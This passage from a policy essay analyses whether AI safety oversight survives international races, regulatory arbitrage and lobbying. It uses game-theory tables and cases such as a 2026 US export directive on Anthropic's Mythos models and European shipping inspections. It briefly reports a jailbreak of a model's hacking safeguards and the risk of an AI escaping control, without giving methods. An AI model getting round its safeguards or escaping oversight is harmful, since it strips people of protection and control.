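| One lax, one strict | Lax 12, strict 3 | Lax 9, strict 3 |
| Both lax | 6 each | 6 each |

When leading is worth 4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is strict, a country gets 12 by being lax and 10 by being strict. If its rival is lax, it gets 6 by being lax and 3 by being strict. Being lax is better either way, so both countries are lax and get 6 each, although each would get 10 if both were strict. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will be strict still gains by being lax.

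When leading is worth only 1 point, the game is a coordination problem. A country facing a strict rival now prefers to be strict, because it gets 10 points instead of 9, and it goes lax only if it fears the rival will. Both strict and both lax are stable outcomes. If a government thinks its rival will be strict with probability p, being strict is the better choice when 10p + 3(1 − p) > 9p + 6(1 − p), or when p is above 75%. Good information about the rival's rules could be enough to keep a government from loosening its own.

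The dilemma disappears if a rule hardly slows anyone, so that falling behind loses a country 1 point and leading gains it 1. Strict oversight is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Sacks's "Obviously not" is a claim about China that evidence could support or refute. It amounts to setting p near zero, and at that value a country should be lax in both columns of the table.

### What China asks of its own developers

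China has regulated AI for years. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists its rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, synthetic media from 2022 and generative AI from 2023. Every service open to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. Developers had completed that filing for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. ITIF's statement that Chinese companies bear "no comparable burden at home" is hard to reconcile with these requirements, although ITIF was also referring to competition and privacy rules.

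The Chinese review has sometimes been slow. Abiri, citing the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. Most later models cleared the process within weeks, once companies had standard documents to submit.

These facts show that China accepts some delay, but they are weaker evidence that it guards against the same dangers. The 2023 rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", and checking a model's political content can delay its release without making it less able to help with a cyberattack. Beijing has also felt competitive pressure. It dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft of those rules, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Beijing's lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public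 statements and successive drafts.

Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China isn't sprinting toward the most powerful AI at any cost. As further evidence of restraint, they note that after Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them. But a government that wanted to win a longer race with its own chips might do the same.

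### Abiri's three premises

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the race argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it requires three premises, all of which he rejects: that a lead gained by deregulating lasts, that oversight causes enough delay to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer on balance.

Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last, citing the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the gap fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion for China. Abiri says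 this is because training keeps getting cheaper, many companies publish their models, and researchers take what they know from one employer to the next.

Abiri's evidence is from early 2025, and the MMLU figure may overstate the convergence because a gap on a test also narrows when both sides approach full marks. Still, Sacks himself now claims a lead of less than a year. Sacks sees a short lead as a reason to risk none of it, while Abiri argues that a lead rivals will soon erase isn't worth a permanent loss of safeguards. Abiri concedes, though, that the trade could be rational if a single year of superiority were decisive.

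Abiri argues that well-designed rules often speed companies up. IBM reported that common standards for documenting data cut the time it needed to clear third-party data by 58%. Britain's financial regulator let companies test products under supervision and shortened the time to authorisation by 40%. Neither example is close to a safety test for a frontier model, and the second compares a fast form of regulation with a slow one, when the comparison that matters in a race is with no review at all. Abiri also admits that bad rules do damage, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

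His argument about Europe is more persuasive. He draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If she is right, Americans can learn little from Europe's example about what a safety rule would cost them.

Abiri disputes the claim that speed brings security, arguing that a country that races without safeguards gives its adversaries the same capabilities a few months later, because models leak and can be stolen. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked in March 2023. Rules requiring developers to secure their models would protect a country's lead, and a government that dropped those rules to move faster could lose that lead sooner.

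A short lead can nevertheless be useful for defence. Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Gold (2026) recounts in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company at first gave it only to selected partners so that they could secure critical software. If a hostile state had reached that level first, defenders would not have had that chance. But Anthropic used its lead by restricting access to the model, much as a cautious regulator might have asked it to.

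### How much of a lead a rule would use up

Whether a rule loses the race depends on how the delay it causes compares with the lead. Estimates of the lead vary because they measure different things. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is a judgement about the United States and China as a whole. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the gap between open and closed models at four months. Anyone can download and run an open model, so this gap indicates how soon a capability becomes available to everyone, in China or elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks alone.

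The delays vary even more. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait before a release, so compliance takes little more than staff time. A federal order of 2 June 2026 provided for a voluntary 30-day review of models' cyber capabilities before release. ERNIE Bot's six-month delay involved a new and badly prepared system.

| Estimate of the lead | Left after a 30-day review | Left after a six-month hold |
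|---|---|---|
| Sacks, 6 to 9 months | 5 to 8 months | 0 to 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 4 months | 3 months | None (2 months behind) |
| AI Security Institute, 4 to 7 months | 3 to 6 months | From 2 months behind to 1 month ahead |

According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in June 2026 endorsed binding pre-release tests like those of the Food and Drug Administration, with government power to block unsafe models. Abiri praises that agency for cutting its median review of new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9, but a wait of 9.9 months would use up even the longest of the three estimated leads. A government that wanted such tests for AI would have to make them many times faster.

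The table also treats every delay as a one-off loss of capability, which is often too pessimistic. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one, and it can use the unreleased model for its own research. In that case the review postpones sales but barely reduces the technical lead. If the review instead stopped all work for a month, a developer with three new models a year would lose three months every year, and a six-month lead would be gone in two years. Delays on the rival's side also offset the loss. If a Chinese company spends three weeks on its own filing, a 30-day American review sets the American company back by only about nine days relative to its rival.

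The race argument is weak against requirements to publish and report, stronger against a long mandatory delay, and strongest against a training halt that binds only one country.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The best reply to Abiri is that a short lead could become decisive if AI systems start doing much of the work of improving AI. He takes a version of this argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the leader's advantages compound while safety discoveries spread to everyone. A country that slowed down for safety would then give up its position in the race, and its rivals would get the safety research anyway.

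Suppose American and Chinese developers both improve by one unit a month, with the Americans six months ahead. At a certain level of capability, AI triples the speed of research. The Americans reach that level first and gain 18 units, instead of 6, in the six months before the Chinese reach it. Their lead is still six months, but it has tripled in capability. A month's delay before the Americans reached that level would reduce this lead by three units instead of one, so a 30-day review that looks minor today would set them back much more.

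Abiri answers that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. None of those technologies improved itself, so the comparison doesn't answer the argument that AI progress compounds. He is more convincing when he argues that nobody could recall a powerful AI system that had escaped control. If research ran three times as fast, a yearly audit that used to cover 12 units of progress would have to cover 36, and a fault could do far more harm before anyone found it. Faster research makes delays more damaging and missed faults more dangerous, which favours oversight that runs alongside development. SB 53 takes a modest step in that direction by requiring regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use.

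### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

Fear of a rival can also lead a government to tighten its control. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against use for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials.

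Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that these included its own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that other publicly available models could find the same minor flaws.

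Two news agencies saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and described its reasoning differently. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries deploying the models. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Perhaps Lutnick named a general danger without giving evidence of a specific one, which would fit Anthropic's complaint about a lack of details.

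The government probably had motives besides rivalry. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

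On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that officials had approved. OpenAI agreed but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

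For 18 days, an administration that had attacked AI rules as a handicap against China exercised more power over a developer than SB 53 gives California. The government also gained promises of information and cooperation. But the oversight was crude. Lutnick published no standard that other developers could follow, and his order restricted people by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Export control experts doubted that he had the authority to issue the order, because customers use these models remotely and the models never leave the country.

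The order may also have helped foreign competitors. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply, but Z.ai must have built the model long before the order, so at most the timing and the advertising were a response. The shutdown still gave customers abroad a reason to choose a model they can run on their own machines, where Washington can't cut off their access.

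## Relocation and competition between jurisdictions

Customers who distrust American controls can switch to a foreign model, and a developer that dislikes a country's rules can try to move out of their reach. Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a laxer jurisdiction's rules apply to it. The possibility of a move may itself weaken oversight, because legislators who expect a company to leave may soften a bill in advance. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the industry group The App Association, warns that if the United States copies Europe's rules for large online platforms, capital and talent "will migrate" elsewhere.

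### Comply, evade or withdraw

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a three-step game between a government and the companies it regulates. The government first decides whether to regulate a technology within its own borders. It usually starts at home because its inspectors and courts are there and enforcing a law abroad is expensive.

Each company then complies, withdraws from the market, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still selling to customers in the original one. The government responds by tolerating the evasion or by extending its law to conduct abroad.

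Companies that supply digital services from a distance can evade rules more easily than companies that sell bulky goods such as cars, which officials can stop at the border. Google, for example, scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allows "fair use", and then offered the service to Europeans. Because the scanning happened outside the EU, Google avoided liability for it under EU copyright law.

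Governments have closed some gaps of this kind. American and European competition authorities once pursued only cartels formed on their own territory, but now prosecute agreements made anywhere if they raise prices at home. The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after a court ruled that the FBI could not make Microsoft hand over emails stored in Europe. The Act requires American companies served with a warrant to hand over data wherever they store it.

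The players may repeat these steps several times before the game settles. The companies may all end up complying, some may comply while others evade, or they may leave the market. The government may also decide not to regulate at all because policing evasion would cost too much. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, even among digital companies, partly because companies know governments can extend their laws.

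### When a threat to leave is credible

Suppose a developer has $1 billion of annual revenue in a country and spends $600 million serving its customers there, leaving a profit of $400 million. Moving its training and research abroad would cost the equivalent of $60 million a year. The table shows its yearly profit from that country under a new safety law, at three possible compliance costs.

| Cost of complying | Comply | Move, and the government tolerates it | Move, and the government extends its law | Withdraw |
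|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $370 million | $340 million | $310 million | 0 |
| $100 million | $300 million | $340 million | $240 million | 0 |
| $500 million | −$100 million | $340 million | −$60 million | 0 |

Suppose relocating costs a developer $60 million. If complying with the safety law costs $30 million, the developer should stay and comply. If compliance costs $100 million, the developer saves $40 million by moving if the government tolerates the move, but loses $60 million if the government extends the law to cover it after it moves. Moving therefore pays only if the developer thinks the chance of an extension is below 40%. A government that has extended its laws before can keep the developer from moving without reducing the cost of compliance.

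A threat to withdraw altogether is credible only when compliance costs more than the $400 million profit. At $500 million, the developer would rather leave than comply, although it would first try moving if it thought the chance of an extension was below 85%. (The loss of $60 million in the bottom row is the cost of a wasted move, after which the developer withdraws anyway.)

The government may not know which row of the table describes its situation. A developer facing a cost of $100 million could claim that the law would cost it $500 million, and officials without technical staff would struggle to check. But the claim may also be true. In that case the threat is useful information, because the country would lose a product that its people value, and the government should consider whether the rule is worth that loss. A company might also accept a loss in one country to discourage other countries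 from copying that country's law, so some threats are credible even where the table suggests they are bluffs.

### When other countries join in

A company that evades regulation by moving to another country can share its gains with that country. The host gets well-paid jobs, exports and tax revenue, so it has a reason to keep its rules lax while people elsewhere bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues treat this as a form of regulatory capture. They give the example of Ireland, which presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base within the EU and had more reason to cater to technology companies as more of them arrived. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives.

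In the example above, suppose a host country offers tax relief worth $50 million a year, which cuts the cost of moving to $10 million. A developer that faces a $100 million rule will move unless it thinks the chance of an extension is above 90%. It may even move to avoid the $30 million rule, which it would have obeyed without the tax relief.

Other governments can respond by extending their own laws, but then a company that sells worldwide may face conflicting legal requirements. The result depends on how much governments disagree and how much the company saves by selling the same product everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues distinguish four outcomes.

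| Outcome | When it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Companies can adapt products cheaply, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection, where warranties differ between the United States and Europe |
| International harmonisation | Different rules are costly, and governments want similar enough things to agree | Competition policy, which authorities coordinate through international bodies |
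| Unilateral imposition | A large market sets a strict rule, companies follow it everywhere, and other governments don't object | USB-C charging ports on iPhones |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost to companies | Google's and Meta's departure from China |

Competition between jurisdictions doesn't have to erode oversight. When each jurisdiction sets its own rules, people who want more protection can have it without imposing it on others, and a government can learn from a neighbour that gets the same protection at lower cost. For AI, though, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional cooperation among friendly countries, because governments increasingly treat AI as a national security matter. They also warn that companies may play governments against each other until rules weaken everywhere, and see this beginning in the campaigns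 against AI safety laws.

### Why strict rules sometimes spread

In a "race to the bottom", each government loosens its rules to attract or keep companies, and its rivals follow. This can be another prisoner's dilemma, in which governments compete for investment instead of a lead in AI.

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, which he called the California effect. California set strict limits on car emissions, manufacturers met them to sell cars there, and other states adopted similar limits. Manufacturers that already comply may support the same rule elsewhere, since it binds their rivals too. ICCT (2017), a briefing on the car industry, also discusses how emission standards spread from one market to others.

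Under what Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect", a company may follow one jurisdiction's strict rule everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions of its product, even if other governments don't copy the rule. When the EU required USB-C charging, Apple switched to USB-C on iPhones sold worldwide, though it could have kept its older Lightning port on those sold outside the EU.

According to Lancieri and colleagues, a strict rule spreads to other jurisdictions when it is set by a large market with a capable regulator and covers something that companies can't easily divide or move elsewhere. Other governments must also care too little to insist on a laxer version.

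Rules on how a company makes a product are also easier to escape by relocating than rules on the product itself. A country's limit on car exhaust applies to every car sold there, wherever it was built, but a manufacturer can escape a limit on factory smoke by building the factory abroad. Similarly, a duty to test every AI model sold in a country covers foreign developers, while a duty that applies only to training within the country gives developers a reason to train elsewhere.

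Some AI safety measures are hard to limit to one country. If a developer tests a model for its ability to help make biological weapons before selling it in Europe, the results are also valid for the same model in America. If it corrects a fault by retraining the model, customers everywhere benefit unless it keeps the old version on sale. But a developer can easily turn a content filter on in one country and off in another, and a report sent to a European office doesn't inform an American regulator unless someone shares it. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU can impose its AI regime on the whole world. Individual practices such as testing could still spread.

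### How far pollution rules moved investment

Economists have long tested whether strict environmental rules drive factories to "pollution havens" with weaker rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed about two decades of this research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*. They found that in the short run, environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity and affect where companies build plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But they judged these effects small compared with general trends in production.

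One study of 42 countries found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%. Another, comparing American states, found that a 10% rise in the relative cost of controlling pollution was associated with a 0.79% fall in foreign investment in manufacturing and a 1.98% fall in the chemical industry. Complying with pollution rules was cheap for most companies. American manufacturing plants spent an average of 0.4% of turnover on it in 2005, and even steelmakers and oil refiners spent only about 1%.

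Some companies moved much more readily, especially over short distances. Within New York State, counties under strict federal air rules received nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties. A study of American states, however, found no systematic effect on where companies built new plants. A company that moves to the next county can keep many of its workers, suppliers and customers. Dechezleprêtre and Sato also report that averages understate the effect on "footloose" industries, which can relocate easily. Parts of AI development may be more like these industries than like steelmaking.

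One study found that American multinationals produced more in countries with lax enforcement, but not in countries with lax standards on paper. A government could therefore compete for investment by sending fewer inspectors, without changing its laws.

The average effects may also be small because governments sometimes exempt the industries they most fear losing, so few companies need to move. Dechezleprêtre and Sato discuss such exemptions as a problem for measurement, but the exemptions also mean that threats to relocate could influence governments even when companies don't move.

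The EU's carbon market is some evidence that a government can regulate without driving companies away. The OECD paper *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* found that the system cut carbon emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, while its economic effects were insignificant or positive. But companies received many of their permits free, which reduced their reason to leave.

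### What a frontier developer can move

A developer can change its legal seat with paperwork. It can train a model on rented computers in another country and copy the finished model back as a file. Researchers can move too, but they need visas and may not want to uproot their families. If a laboratory loses half its team in a move, that may delay its work more than complying with the law would have.

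Data centres are hard to move because they depend on buildings, cooling equipment and large connections to the power grid. A company can build its next one elsewhere, though, so a strict law may affect new investment long before it affects existing sites. A country with spare electricity has some protection, because a laxer rival without enough power can't offer a developer what it needs. If a developer does leave, its customers in that country remain there.

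A developer can less easily escape a law by relocating if the law applies to sales rather than to the location of the company's headquarters. The EU's AI Act covers models on the EU market wherever the company is based. Foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU, according to *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google ещё до их запуска* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market.

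The Commission has already used its authority over companies based outside Europe. In late August 2026, it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, for information about safety and security, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, but the Commission could have questioned far fewer companies if its authority covered only those headquartered in Europe.

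Rules that apply only when a developer sells in a jurisdiction still leave gaps. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. Developers may therefore have an incentive to train abroad, as Google had an incentive to scan books in America. A law that applied only to sales would also not cover a dangerous model that a developer trained elsewhere and used only in its own laboratory.

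### Threats and delays in Europe

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU. He objected that the draft might class models such as GPT-4 as "high risk". "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating", he said (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He added that OpenAI would try to comply, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible".

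Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called Altman's threat to quit Europe over regulation attempted blackmail (Malay Mail, 2023). Two days after his first remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023). According to The Decoder (2023), the company would obviously never cede a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

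The episode is weak evidence that exit threats work. Altman's words were conditional, and a company that couldn't meet a requirement would have to stop selling in the EU. The final act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of classing them all as high-risk, which partly met his objection. But DW quotes Altman as having heard, before he withdrew the threat, that the draft was "going to get pulled back", so a change may already have been under discussion. OpenAI later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, and in August 2026 it said it would comply with the new rules.

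Companies delay products in Europe more often than they leave. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

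GovAI counted 68 cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Data protection law caused most of the regulatory problems, particularly through its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, although the act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

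Companies have given different reasons for delaying products in Europe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that Apple attributed its delays to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI to the AI Act, and Meta to data protection law. Fortune (2025) published an argument that regulation was keeping products such as OpenAI's video generator Sora from Europeans and holding back innovation.

European customers have usually lost little from delayed releases. The longest delay for a leading model was 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU, though developers there could build on the model from the start. GovAI found no delays among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. Delays may have declined because companies have learned to comply, because regulators have clarified the law, or because companies now have more to gain from selling everywhere.

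Launch delays can still put pressure on a government, because voters and businesses notice a missing product and officials may loosen a rule to get it sooner. Loosening a privacy rule, however, would not weaken AI safety oversight. GovAI's figures cover launches, so they don't show whether a developer has moved its headquarters or training to avoid a safety law. Google and Meta's departure from China shows that companies sometimes give up a very large market, though the rules they rejected there went far beyond testing for dangerous capabilities.

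### Flags of convenience and port inspection

Shipping has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A ship's flag state, the country where its owner registers it, is responsible for ensuring that it meets safety standards. Owners can choose a "flag of convenience", a flag state with which they have little other connection, often because it offers lower costs or weaker supervision. Registries that earn fees from shipowners have little reason to inspect strictly, and some left both inspection and certification to private companies. As a result, substandard ships stayed at sea.

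In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged oil tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* attributes the accident to a steering failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management. France suffered the damage, though Liberia was responsible for supervising the ship.

Several European maritime authorities had just agreed to check living and working conditions on foreign ships. According to the Paris MoU's own history, public anger after the spill pushed them toward a broader agreement that also covered safety at sea and pollution. Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in January 1982, according to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, and it took effect that July. It now has 27 member authorities, although Russia's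 membership is suspended.

Under the Paris MoU, inspectors board foreign ships in port and can detain a ship until its owner corrects serious faults. Members promise to apply the same standards whatever flag a ship flies, so changing flags no longer lets an owner escape inspection. The memorandum also mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. If Rotterdam inspected strictly and Antwerp didn't, shipowners could send their worst ships to Antwerp, and ports would compete for ships by weakening inspections, as flag states had by weakening their rules.

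The members also use past inspection results to decide which ships to inspect more often. The Paris MoU (2018) ranks flag states by the inspections and detentions of their ships over three years, and each ship's risk profile determines how often it faces a periodic inspection. A registry that tolerates substandard ships can therefore make trading in Europe harder for the owners it wants to attract.

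In 2025 inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 9,879 (60%). They detained ships 688 times and banned 19 from the region's ports, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 3.15% in 2018. A higher rate could mean that ships are getting worse or that inspectors are better at choosing which ones to board, so the rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

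The authorities in a similar agreement for Asia and the Pacific claim more direct success. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* summarises their annual report, which says that accident rates have fallen in strong correlation with the detention rate. The authorities are judging their own work, however, and better ship design or navigation could also have reduced accidents.

Port inspection hasn't ended arbitrage, and some owners now use false papers. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Paris memorandum's committee discussed a growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates. AI regulators would face a harder version of this problem. A ship has to enter port, where inspectors can examine its hull, engine and crew, but a developer can sell access to a model over the internet while keeping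 the model on computers abroad. A regulator then needs the developer's cooperation, or a credible threat to close the market, to examine more than the model's answers.

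## Lobbying, campaign money and expertise

A regulator that needs a developer's cooperation to examine a model often also needs the developer's help to understand it. Companies that know more than their regulators can influence a rule while officials are still deciding what it should require. They can also lobby legislators and fund election campaigns. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, redirects regulation from the public interest to its own, but in arguments about AI, people often use the term for any rule that a company likes.

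### Why small groups often win

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a government can give them things the market can't, such as subsidies, fixed prices and limits on new competitors. In return, industries give politicians votes and money.

Organised groups have an advantage over the general public in lobbying because each member has more at stake. Suppose a safety test would cost five AI developers $20 million each a year and prevent accidents that would cost 300 million people an average of $1 each. The country would gain from the test, which would prevent $300 million in losses at a cost of $100 million. But avoiding a $20 million expense is enough to justify each developer hiring lawyers and lobbyists, while few citizens would spend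 an afternoon campaigning to save $1. The five companies can also plan a joint campaign in one meeting.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, and farmers who carried produce by truck wanted high ones. After allowing for road quality, he found higher limits in states where farms had more trucks. Limits were also higher where railway journeys were longer, because trucks at the time competed with trains mainly over short distances.

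Stigler was mostly interested in industries that use rules to keep rivals out, as when a profession persuades a state to require a licence. An AI developer would be doing this if it persuaded a state to require a licence only rich companies could afford. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which an industry weakens or removes the rules that bind it, as a developer would if it persuaded a state to drop an audit for its own benefit. Critics accuse AI developers of both.

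### What counts as proof of capture

Carpenter and the historian David Moss edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) partly because they thought scholars diagnosed capture on too little evidence. An industry may benefit from a rule that also serves the public, so the benefit alone doesn't prove capture. Under their definition, regulation is captured only if it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

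Carpenter's test has three steps. The researcher must first say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that someone could refute it. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that standard and toward what the industry wanted, and finally that the industry sought the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but less than it should. A safety law that lacks an audit requirement could be weakly captured and still be worth keeping.

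### Studies of AI companies' influence

Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named control of information. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others, which is closer to corrosive capture than to the kind Stigler described. These counts show how many experts thought a channel mattered, but not how often companies used it or whether it worked.

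According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who recognise that they don't understand a subject turn to experts, who in AI often work for the dominant companies. An official might then accept a company's view of which tests are feasible without being able to check it.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this advantage in public comments to American regulators. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, mass mailings and unsuitable files. They used software to extract the sources each comment cited. If businesses were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should have cited a great deal of it.

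Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. But trade associations usually represent businesses, and they cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, so an industry may divide the work between its members and its associations.

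The study is good evidence against one form of information capture, but it covers only written comments. A company can also brief officials privately, or show them unpublished test results that nobody else could produce. The study's business category includes companies of every kind, so the results may not hold for frontier developers. Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether the comments changed any rules, but they cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text.

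*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events. Two team members read each of 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Attempts to influence public debate were common, as were cases of companies breaking laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles.

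The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24% of the researchers' collection and 5% of the Reuters articles. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two readers coded each article, and before they discussed their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had nothing in common in 35. They settled most of these differences by discussion and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on.

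Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaks a copyright law hasn't redirected the law or the officials who enforce it. "Hyping technologies" and "playing victim" are attempts to influence people, and they may fail. Birhane and colleagues state that they don't try to measure how much capture occurs.

Counts of lobbying can even mislead researchers about the direction of its effect. Suppose companies' lobbyists hold 100 meetings in a state that is considering a strict AI bill and five in a state that is considering none. The first state passes its bill with a few concessions, and the second passes no AI law. A researcher comparing the two would find more lobbying where the law was stricter, because the strict bill attracted the lobbyists. A company whose opposition is already well known might also discourage a bill without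 holding any meetings. To show that influence changed an outcome, a researcher needs similar cases with and without the pressure, or records that connect a request to a particular clause.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and it made developers responsible for guarding against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The original bill would also have created a new state agency and required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

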